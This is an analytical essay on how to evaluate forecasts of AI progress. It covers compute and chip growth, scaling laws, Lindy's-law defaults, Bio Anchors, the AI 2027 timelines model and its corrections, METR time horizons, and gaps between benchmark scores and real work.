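Anyone who assumes steady input growth has to explain how training runs can grow fivefold a year when chip sales grow 2.5-fold. They can do this by using a larger share of the chips. In 2025, Epoch estimated that a leading training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it was running. If that share doubles every year, it reaches 10% in 2027, 40% in 2029 and 80% in 2030. Several companies train leading models at the same time, and they also need chips to serve their users.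 Fivefold growth therefore probably can't last beyond about 2029 unless chip sales grow faster or training runs get longer. It is reasonable to assume fivefold growth in a forecast for 2027, but not in one for 2032.

Predicting a slowdown from inputs is also hard. In the same year as *AI in 2030*, Epoch published *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, which predicted that growth in companies' total computing power would soon slow. Small developers can rent chips immediately, but as they grow they have to buy chips (about half a year), then build data centres (one to three years), and eventually need new chip factories (four or five years). Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay, which would move a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

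At the time, OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The delays may still matter at larger scales, but they didn't slow OpenAI's spending in the first year after the forecast.

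#### From inputs to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned the argument from inputs into a formula. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need computing power too. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, then in the long run

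growth rate of the horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If all three stay constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues applied this model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% success arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

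They checked the formula on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They call this evidence limited, partly because the gains seemed to level off in the largest models.

The formula also assumes that computing power, rather than researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. The paper acknowledges that this rules out a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms without more chips. METR's best guess is that AI use explains most of Anthropic's speed-up, which suggests that the assumption is already failing.

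Recent history also fits badly if we take chip sales as the input. After 2023, chip sales doubled about half as often, while time horizons grew faster. One explanation is a delay. Chips sold in 2023 may have trained the models of 2024 and 2025, in which case growth in time horizons should slow soon. Another is that leading companies kept growing faster than the industry. A third is that raw computing power is the wrong measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which total computing power grew 2.6-fold. These explanations lead to different forecasts, so a forecaster who relies on inputs needs to say which input they mean, whose it is, and how long it takes to affect time horizons.

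### Scaling laws also need explaining

The link from inputs to better models rests on scaling laws. These are measured relationships between a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) and the resources that went into training it. In a simple form,

loss = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and k and α come from fitting the curve. If α were 0.1, for illustration, halving the removable part of the loss would take 1,024 times as much compute. The whole increase that Epoch projected for 2030 would buy about one such halving.

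Despite the name, a scaling law is closer to what Popper called a trend. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that we "still do not know" why loss follows this kind of curve or what determines the exponent. They are optimistic because Kepler's, Boyle's and Ohm's laws also began as unexplained regularities. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) is more cautious, warning that the exponents may not be universal and that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how researchers fit it.

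The best partial explanation so far comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They start from two properties of text that anyone can measure. The statistical link between two words weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next word falls towards a floor as a reader sees more of the preceding words, with the remaining gap shrinking as n^(−γ). (This β is unrelated to the one in Whitfill and colleagues' formula.) In a training set of P words, random noise has a size of about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect only links stronger than that. This limits it to distances of up to about P^(1/(2β)). Putting that distance into the second relationship gives

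removable loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The prediction has no adjustable parameters, and it closely matched small models trained on short stories and on Wikipedia articles. It applies only when data, rather than computing power or model size, is the bottleneck.

A rival explanation is that the cause lies inside the model. In the toy models of *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), loss falls with an exponent of one third when a softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, learns to concentrate on a few options. Earlier work on this mechanism found that it doesn't need any special structure in the data. A curve that comes from the statistics of human text could change when companies switch to AI-generated data, whereas one that comes from the softmax could continue through that switch but not through a change in the network's design.

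A scaling law forecasts only a model's error in predicting text, even if the law holds forever. Epoch's *AI in 2030* separates several things people mean when they claim that scaling is "hitting a wall". The law could break, it could hold while useful abilities improve less than expected, or it could hold while further scaling gets too expensive. Epoch found little evidence of the first two and thought the third had merit, but didn't expect it to stop growth before 2030.

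Epoch also conceded that scaling does not show in advance when a new ability will appear. In 2025, it gave proving a substantial new theorem without human help as an example of a task on which scaling had brought no visible improvement. By August 2026, according to its *Data Insights*, 6% of new mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

### Arguing from ignorance with Lindy's law

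In May 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offered Lindy's law as a default for people who don't trust any of these models. He dated the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so by this rule it should last about another seven years, as long as it has lasted so far. He put the chance of it ending within two years at 22%.

The reasoning starts from the assumption that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If the trend has lasted t years and will last T in all, the fraction t/T is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that t/T is at most t/(t + s). Therefore

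chance of lasting at least s more years = t ÷ (t + s)

This is a Pareto distribution with an index of 1. For t = 7 and s = 2, the chance that the trend lasts two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within that time is 2/9, or about 22%. The chance of lasting falls to one half when s equals t, so the median is seven more years.

Alexander also calls the seven years an average, but the mean of this distribution is infinite, because very long durations remain too likely. A Pareto distribution whose mean is another seven years has an index of 2. Its median is only 2.9 more years, and it gives a 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, chance of the trend ending within two years. The choice of index nearly doubles that chance, and Alexander says he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution even means for AI.

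The start date matters just as much. The table uses an index of 1 and counts from 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age | Chance of ending within two years | Median end | Chance of lasting until 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks took over image recognition | 14 years | 13% | 2040 | 78% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 years | 18% | 2035 | 69% |
| 2019, the usual start of the "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% | 2033 | 64% |
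| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 2028 | 33% |

The right row depends on what counts as the same trend. Alexander's rule uses the time since a trend last "changes shape". METR's doubling time shortened in 2024, so by that wording the last row applies to METR's chart. Speeding up also counts as a change of shape, so the 22% is the chance that the trend either speeds up or slows down, and the chance of a plateau must be lower.

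The rule is meant for cases of complete ignorance, and Alexander grants that AI isn't quite one. Forecasters don't know why scaling laws hold, but they do know how data centres work and what they cost, which rules out some of the futures the rule allows. If OpenAI's spending on compute tripled every year for another seven years, it would rise from $50 billion to about $109 trillion, close to the world's current annual output. Spending growth has to slow well before then. Capabilities could then keep improving at the same pace only if better algorithms or AI researchers made up the difference. A forecaster who expects that is no longer arguing from ignorance and should defend the claim directly.

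### Two lists of failed forecasts

Alexander supports the default with a list of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early. He puts the sigmoid that researchers fitted to METR's data in early 2026 first, ahead of the official projections for solar power and birth rates. He notes that South Korea's birth rate may finally have flattened.

*Generalizing from One Trend* gives examples of the opposite mistake, including *Dow 36,000*, a 1999 book that predicted a huge rise in American share prices shortly before the dot-com crash, and 1980s fiction in which Japanese corporations ran the world. Another example is Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968), which predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Population grew by even more than Ehrlich had thought would bring disaster, but food production grew as well, so his mistake was to infer the harm from the trend.

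Neither list shows how often trends continue, because both authors picked cases after they knew the outcome. Alexander's list contains no correctly predicted plateaus, and the other contains no successful extrapolations, though its author grants that people have often badly underestimated a new technology. A useful count would start from a set of trends chosen before anyone knew how they ended. Farmer and Lafond's set of 53 technologies comes closer, though they dropped technologies that hadn't improved.

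Airspeed is Alexander's own example of a trend that stopped. The record climbed for about 70 years until 1976, when an American SR-71 set the current one. Someone using Lindy's law that year would have estimated a 3% chance of the trend ending within two years. One bad result doesn't refute a probabilistic rule, but this one shows a weakness in Lindy's law, which gives more confidence the longer a trend has run, even when its limit is close. Alexander thinks that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next kind of engine.

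### A chain of breakthroughs

Airspeed kept rising only as long as a new kind of engine replaced each one that had reached its limit. Some people see AI progress the same way, as a series of S-curves that looks like one exponential only because a new method has always arrived in time. On this view, growing inputs aren't enough to sustain the trend, so a forecaster has to estimate how often breakthroughs come, how much each one adds and how long it keeps producing gains.

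Reasoning models show that one breakthrough may drive progress for only a short time. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could sustain their pace of scaling up reinforcement learning for only one or two years, after which progress has to come from other sources.

If breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady rate r per year, the chance of none in the next s years is e^(−r × s). Someone who counts three since 2019 gets a rate of 0.43 a year and a 42% chance of none in the next two years. Someone who counts six gets 18%. Deciding what counts as a breakthrough is as subjective as choosing a start date for Lindy's law. The rate may also change, since research effort is growing while ideas may be getting harder to find. The two-part sigmoid model, which levels off unless another breakthrough arrives, in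 effect sets the rate to zero without justification.

Popper argued, more basically, that no society can predict its own future knowledge, because predicting a discovery in full would mean having already made it. This rules out forecasting what the next breakthrough will be, but not how often breakthroughs come. Solar panels and transistors improved through many separate inventions that nobody foresaw, and their costs still fell fairly steadily. How well AI trends can be forecast depends on whether progress comes from many small improvements, which average out, or from a few large ones, which don't. The jump in 2024 suggests that large ones matter, which is a reason for wider error ranges.

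### A mechanism with limits, or a stated default

An argument passes this check if it identifies the mechanism behind the trend and when that mechanism would stop working. It also passes if it openly relies on a default and gives the assumptions, including when the trend started and what would count as its end. Whitfill and colleagues meet the first condition even though one of their assumptions no longer holds, because they stated it clearly enough for readers to notice. Alexander comes close to meeting the second. Kwa and colleagues discussed what might change METR's trend, but their forecast of a one-month horizon just keeps the doubling time constant.

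Adding the condition can change a forecast a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, which is 3.8 doublings short of one month of work. At about four months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon around May 2027. That date assumes companies keep raising their spending on training about 3.5-fold a year. If spending stopped growing in 2026 and horizons slowed in proportion to training compute, as Whitfill and colleagues' formula implies, each doubling would take about 16 months and the date would move to early 2031.

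## Find the assumptions that decide the answer in a multi-part forecast

Many published forecasts of advanced AI combine dozens of assumptions, some measured and some guessed, into a single date. One or two of them usually decide the answer, so checking them all with equal care would waste most of the effort. Forecasters find these with a sensitivity analysis, changing each assumption in turn and recording how far the date moves. In one forecast, changing the assumed growth of spending on training moved the predicted date of a one-month horizon from 2027 to 2031.

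### Compute available and compute needed

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra's draft report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimates how much computing power it would take to train such an AI and how much developers will be able to use. The forecast date is when the available computing power reaches the amount needed.

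For the supply, Cotra started from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ operations to train. She then estimated the growth in companies' spending, in the computing power a dollar buys, and in the efficiency of algorithms, and multiplied the three to get the growth in effective compute.

Nobody could measure the need, so Cotra used several guesses based on biology, the "anchors". Some start from the computation a human brain does and differ in how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. The largest counts the computation of all animal brains in evolutionary history, and treats everything except nematode worms as a rounding error. Cotra gave each anchor a weight. The weights add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are far too low, according to Epoch AI. The forecast is then a weighted sum over the anchors:

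chance of arrival by year Y = Σ (weight of anchor × chance that effective compute has reached it by Y)

Cotra forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, defining it as AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. The median, the date with even odds on either side, was about 2050.

### How one growth rate cost ten years

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compared these assumptions with what happened next. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. The effect on the date comes from one division:

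years needed = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and Alexander puts the distance at twelve of them. At 3.6-fold a year, crossing it takes 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold it takes 12 ÷ 1.029, or about 12 years. Counting from 2020, that is 2042 against 2032. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because the report expected growth in spending to slow.)

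As with METR's doubling time, an error in the growth rate compounds. A forecast that underestimates yearly growth by a factor of three is more than 500,000 times too low after twelve years. Cotra's estimate of the compute needed would have had to be wrong by that same factor to cause an equally large error. The much-criticized assumptions about nematodes therefore hardly mattered. Alexander reports that the estimates barely change with every anchor removed except the most plausible one, a human brain that plans hours to days ahead.

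Most of the error came from the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra wrote that this part of the model had received the least time, and relied mainly on one study of image classifiers. In that study, Hernandez and Brown reran six models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model that started the boom in neural networks. The amount halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain a year. Cotra suspected that progress on a narrow, well-defined test would be faster than progress towards transformative AI, and lowered the figure to about 1.3-fold. Later estimates for leading models were about threefold a year. Researchers have since found that the measured speed of progress varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task with little left to gain.

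| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, as Cotra assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| 1.7-fold, the image study unadjusted | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| 3.0-fold, later estimate | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| 3.0-fold, with computing power also corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

The other inputs held up well. Cotra came close on spending and chip prices, and so more or less predicted the boom in data centres.

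Tom Davidson's later model added the help that AI would give to AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But it kept similar growth rates, so it had the same fault. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured rates into Davidson's model in 2025, the median came out at 2030.

### What the critics saw

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. He argued that if you don't understand how something works, the numbers you make up for it have no connection to reality, even after you average them. He also expected the calculation to become obsolete, because either deep learning would pay off early or people would find a better approach well before the 2050s.

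The blogger Nostalgebraist thought that the report's many parts disguised its dependence on one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Nostalgebraist was right that a complicated model can depend on one or two parameters. Moore's law was the wrong one to pick, since nothing has yet depended on chips improving into the 2040s. But Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the report's forecast for algorithms rested on one paper and very little research.

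Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, made the most practical criticism. He argued that Bio Anchors gave too narrow a range of dates because it used single fixed values for the halving time of computing prices and for algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had discussed which inputs mattered and given readers a tool for changing them, but the report still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. A range of 1.3 to 3 for the yearly gain from algorithms would by itself have spread the dates over nine years, as the table shows.

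Alexander defends the forecast by saying its hard parts worked. Progress has mostly come from effective compute, the scaling laws have mostly held, and correcting one parameter would have made the forecast nearly right. People who side with Yudkowsky reply that a rough estimate built from guesses works only when each guess is roughly right. Five guesses that are each off by a factor of two usually make the total wrong by less than a factor of five, because some errors cancel, but one wild guess ruins the total. They argue that a process that produces nematodes as a serious candidate should make people doubt its other results. They also say reasoning models, which improve by using more computing power when they answer, are the kind of new approach Yudkowsky predicted.

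The reply is right that errors don't cancel when they are in a growth rate. It is weaker on the need for a new approach, because Crox's corrected rates describe training alone and still closed most of the gap. But Alexander's case also has a weakness, because the corrected date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, not something that has happened. AI has not yet had the impact of the Industrial Revolution, so nobody can say whether the twelve orders of magnitude were right.

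### The *AI 2027* timelines model

By 2025 forecasters could use benchmark trends instead of brains to estimate the compute needed. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for each human engineer. The simpler of its two methods extends the trend in METR's time horizons.

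1. Start from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, with a range from 16 hours to two years.
3. Choose a doubling time. They used 4.5 months, with a range from 2.5 to 9.
4. Choose the shape of the curve. Lifland gave 45% to constant doubling times, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.
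5. Add about four months to make the AI cheap and fast enough, adjust for companies keeping their newest models to themselves, and speed everything up as AI begins to help with research.

A program draws a value for each input from its range, works out a date, and repeats this many times. The spread of the dates is the forecast.

Lifland and Jurkovic chose horizons that differ about 80-fold, yet both got a median in 2027. Step 4 explains much of this agreement. If the current doubling time is T and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, n doublings take T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1. However large n is, the total never exceeds 10 × T, which is 45 months here. The table counts from March 2025 and leaves out the speed-up from AI research.

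| Each doubling takes | 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work | 15 minutes to 10 years of work | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 71 months | 168 months | Never |
| The same time | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 10% less than the last | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

The disagreement about the required horizon changes the forecast by 28 months if doubling times stay constant, but by eight months if they shrink. The 10% figure therefore matters more than the required horizon the two forecasters argued about, and the April 2025 model included no range for that figure.

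### Why horizons might grow superexponentially

METR's data can't establish this curve, so the case for it depends on what a long horizon means. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes people. If an AI is eventually better than the best people at tasks of every length, there is no length at which it starts to fail, so its horizon is infinite. If developers can build that AI with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to go from hours to infinity over a finite increase in compute. Steady exponential growth can't do that, so at some point the growth must become faster than exponential. METR's note on the limits of time horizons calls this a good argument.

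A looser argument is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year projects mostly takes planning, splitting up work and noticing mistakes. Those skills carry over between projects, so an AI that acquires them should improve on many long tasks at once.

The physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed critique of the model and disputed both arguments. METR scores an AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it does better than a person. People succeed less often on longer tasks, and a superhuman AI might too, so its horizon would be very long but finite. On the skills argument, current AI learns from examples, and there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short jobs than for year-long ones.

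The *AI 2027* team answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that a finite horizon is possible but less likely, and that they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. It is still unclear when the growth speeds up. Lifland guesses from experience of coding projects that the effect becomes substantial for tasks of weeks to months, but the model starts it at 15 minutes. Lifland tested the model's curve by estimating how hard each doubling would be before looking at what the estimates implied, and found the curve too aggressive at short horizons. The team kept it because they found no better curve that was as simple.

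### Errors that a hindcast found

titotal also objected that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on the starting horizon. Replace 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, and the horizon still becomes infinite after 45 months. The team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on the AI's ability and not on the calendar. That is a sensible rule, but it means that the inputs are linked. A sensitivity analysis that changes one of them and leaves the other alone will produce nonsense like this.

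The most useful test was to run the model backwards. The model assumes that AI made research about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it about 8.5 times as fast. For earlier dates, it gave multipliers below 1, as if AI tools had slowed research down. This was a bug: the program interpolated the whole multiplier instead of the gain (the multiplier minus 1), which grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the bug produced a 3.06-fold speedup instead of a 1.87-fold one. Fixing this alone moved the median nine months later. The team admitted that they hadn't run the backward test before publishing.

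Other faults in the presentation could mislead readers about how the forecast was made. The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", opens with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning research problems. The simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen, partly informed by that curve. The team said that the write-up had included the chosen dates. They clarified the write-up and later dropped RE-Bench from their modelling. The curve in the scenario's best-known graph was also only a simplified illustration, with a bug of its own, so people who compared new AI models with it weren't testing the forecast.

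Together, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team argues that a model with such errors is still better than intuition alone, and that 30% is high enough to matter. The corrections undermine the simulation's original odds but not *AI 2027*'s claim that the date was plausible.

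### Five years apart with the same model

Professional forecasters at FutureSearch ran the benchmarks-and-gaps method with their own inputs. The method adds up the months needed to close seven gaps between an AI that does very well on RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. The gaps include time horizon, handling large codebases, and working without ready-made tests. The table adds up the central estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

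| Forecaster | Time horizon | Six other gaps | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 16 | 17 | 2027 |
| Lifland | 18 | 25 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | 13 | 62 | 2032 |

FutureSearch's estimate for the time horizon was the lowest of the three, so its later date comes entirely from the other gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic say they estimated most of those much less rigorously. *Comments on AI 2027* adds that such lists of gaps have a poor record, because people discover new ones once AI has closed the old ones. All three forecasters gave the same date or a later one once they had allowed for factors outside the model.

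### One parameter and 22 years

The team published a new model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) bases only some of its inputs on data and the rest on intuitive guesses. With Lifland's central values, it predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model did. Very little of that shift came from new evidence about AI. About two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it automates coding, a year from counting the computing power that experiments need, a year from slower growth in computing power and staff, and a year from other revised inputs, mostly about time horizons.

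According to METR's note, changing the "doubling difficulty growth factor" can move the first automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, from 2028 to 2050. This parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last, and in the old model it was 0.9. The swing is smaller with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, where switching to constant doublings moved the median from 2029 to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years as well brought it back to 2030. The data can't settle either assumption, and their effects partly cancel, so a reader who saw only the median would not know about either.

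Thomas Kwa, one of the METR paper's main authors, responded with a smaller model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters where the team's has 33, and leaves time horizons out. It follows f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. Since people still have to do the rest, AI speeds research up by

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

Kwa guessed that in January 2026 f was between 0.25 and 0.5, a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. As effective compute grows, f rises along a sigmoid towards 1. The median date for 99% automation is mid-2032. In Kwa's chart of how that date changes with each parameter, the two that matter most are how quickly better algorithms get harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Setting one of them to a pessimistic value still gives a date before 2036.

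The Bio Anchors report needed a chart like this, but Kwa's has the same gap. Kwa assumes a single value for the current rate of algorithmic progress, fivefold a year, and fixes the future growth of computing power and staff in advance. The chart can't show how the forecast would change if these assumptions were wrong, even though Kwa lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties.

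### Replacing a guess with something measurable

In August 2026 the *AI 2027* team accepted that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) said that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The team now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. The simplest version of their forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

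Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Other reasonable inputs move the date much less than the growth factor did:

- An uplift of 1.2 today, the top of the range METR found in a study it thought was biased downwards, gives May 2029.
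- A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the team derived from surveys of Anthropic staff, gives November 2027.
- A target of 32 instead of 20 gives September 2028.

The inputs remain uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift from AI in April 2026, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A better study could settle how large the uplift is today, but not how hard it will be to get from a one-year horizon to a two-year one.

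Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave basically the same date. Their agreement is weaker support for that date than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three estimates and they all use the same model. The team acknowledges that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

Three months later, after METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%. thezvi, looking at the same report, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%. METR's finding changed the team's estimate of how much AI speeds up research before fully automating it,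 the same input that had pushed their median about two years later in December 2025.

### What the forecaster should publish

Readers should accept a multi-part forecast only if it comes with a sensitivity analysis that covers every input, including those the forecaster held fixed. The analysis should start with growth rates, because Bio Anchors got one wrong. It should also vary linked inputs together and treat the shape of the curve as an input. Running the model thousands of times is not a substitute, because the spread of dates reflects only the uncertainties the forecaster included. For example, the end of Lifland's 80% range for the first method moved from 2039 in April 2025 to 2052 a month later, after changes to the model.

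Each uncertain input should have a range instead of a single value, and a label showing whether it comes from data or judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic's table nearly did this, giving a range and a reason for most inputs. But their write-up left readers to work out that the RE-Bench curve didn't determine the result.

When reasonable inputs give dates decades apart, the median depends mostly on how the forecaster weighted those inputs, so each date should be given with its assumptions. With Kokotajlo's settings from December 2025, an automated coder arrives in 2029 if each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and in 2034 if not. Such a forecast can support the claim that an early date is possible, but not that it is likely. It gives no more support to the claim that decades remain. Bio Anchors put its median around 2050, which turned out to be too late.

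## Check the step from test scores to real work and to harm

Forecasts of a one-month horizon or an automated coder are mostly forecasts of test results. For a claim about danger to hold, the AI must also do comparable work outside the tests, and that ability must lead to harm. These two steps rest on different evidence and either can fail alone, though forecasters often treat them as one. Ehrlich, for example, was right that population would grow but wrong that the growth would lead to famine.

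### Where METR's horizons stop applying

In METR's note on limitations, one of the 2025 paper's main authors warns that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. METR's method gave similar horizons for maths and software. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model has to work from what it sees on a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceive images poorly. If horizons double every seven months, computer use is 37 to 47 months behind software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

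Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues listed some of the differences themselves, and Witkin quotes them: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit resources or penalize mistakes. Kwa and colleagues also rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Their results were fairly consistent across the levels of messiness they had, which is some evidence that the trend carries over to messier work, but they had no tasks from the upper half of the scale.

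All the tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months require collaboration. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI can do a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it can do one with no feedback at all. METR's author thinks there is no right answer, because no task in the set includes a conversation with a person. Anyone whose forecast relies on a horizon of years has to decide which meaning they intend.

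Epoch AI points out that real tasks often need success rates of 95% or higher, and a METR author notes that some tasks are worth automating only at 98% or more. Time horizons are much shorter at those rates. Under METR's formula, with the slope typical of the 2025 paper, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8 hours, a 95% horizon of 1.3 hours and a 98% horizon of 26 minutes. Raising the 98% horizon to 40 hours would take another 6.5 doublings, or 28 months at the rate since 2023. These figures only illustrate the size of the effect, since METR can't measure success rates that high.

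How reliable an agent has to be depends on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose a job takes four hours by hand. If checking an agent's attempt takes 15 minutes, a 50% success rate cuts the expected human time to two and a quarter hours. If checking takes three hours, using the agent raises the expected human time to five hours.

AI also seems weakest at work that is hard to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, one question per agent, with six days to work on it. The original authors then reviewed the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with $3,000 each for model use, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, and their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could read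 the literature and run hundreds of experiments without help, but they gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, based on poor or synthetic data, and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew an AI had written them, and companies have since released stronger models.

### The gap inside OpenAI and Google

*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compared benchmark trends with records of how AI companies use their own models. It found that AI could do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times higher, or roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI.

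Those benchmark estimates come from a rule of thumb that every five points on ECI double the 80% horizon, not from METR measurements. They still seem about right. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update gives models such as GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a work week, citing The Information. An 80% horizon is usually about a fifth as long, which would be about eight hours.

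The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) come from real requests its researchers made to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded at each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. In November OpenAI published an update on tasks that agents completed on their own.

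| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam raised OpenAI's 80% horizon to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. That is reasonable, but the size of the allowance matters a lot. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, an observed success rate of 80% would mean that the agent succeeded at 89% of the possible ones. METR's formula puts the 89% horizon at less than half the 80% one, so the impossible tasks would more than halve the measured 80% horizon. They would lower the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. A few percentage points of bad data can therefore change the 33-fold gap by a factor of two.

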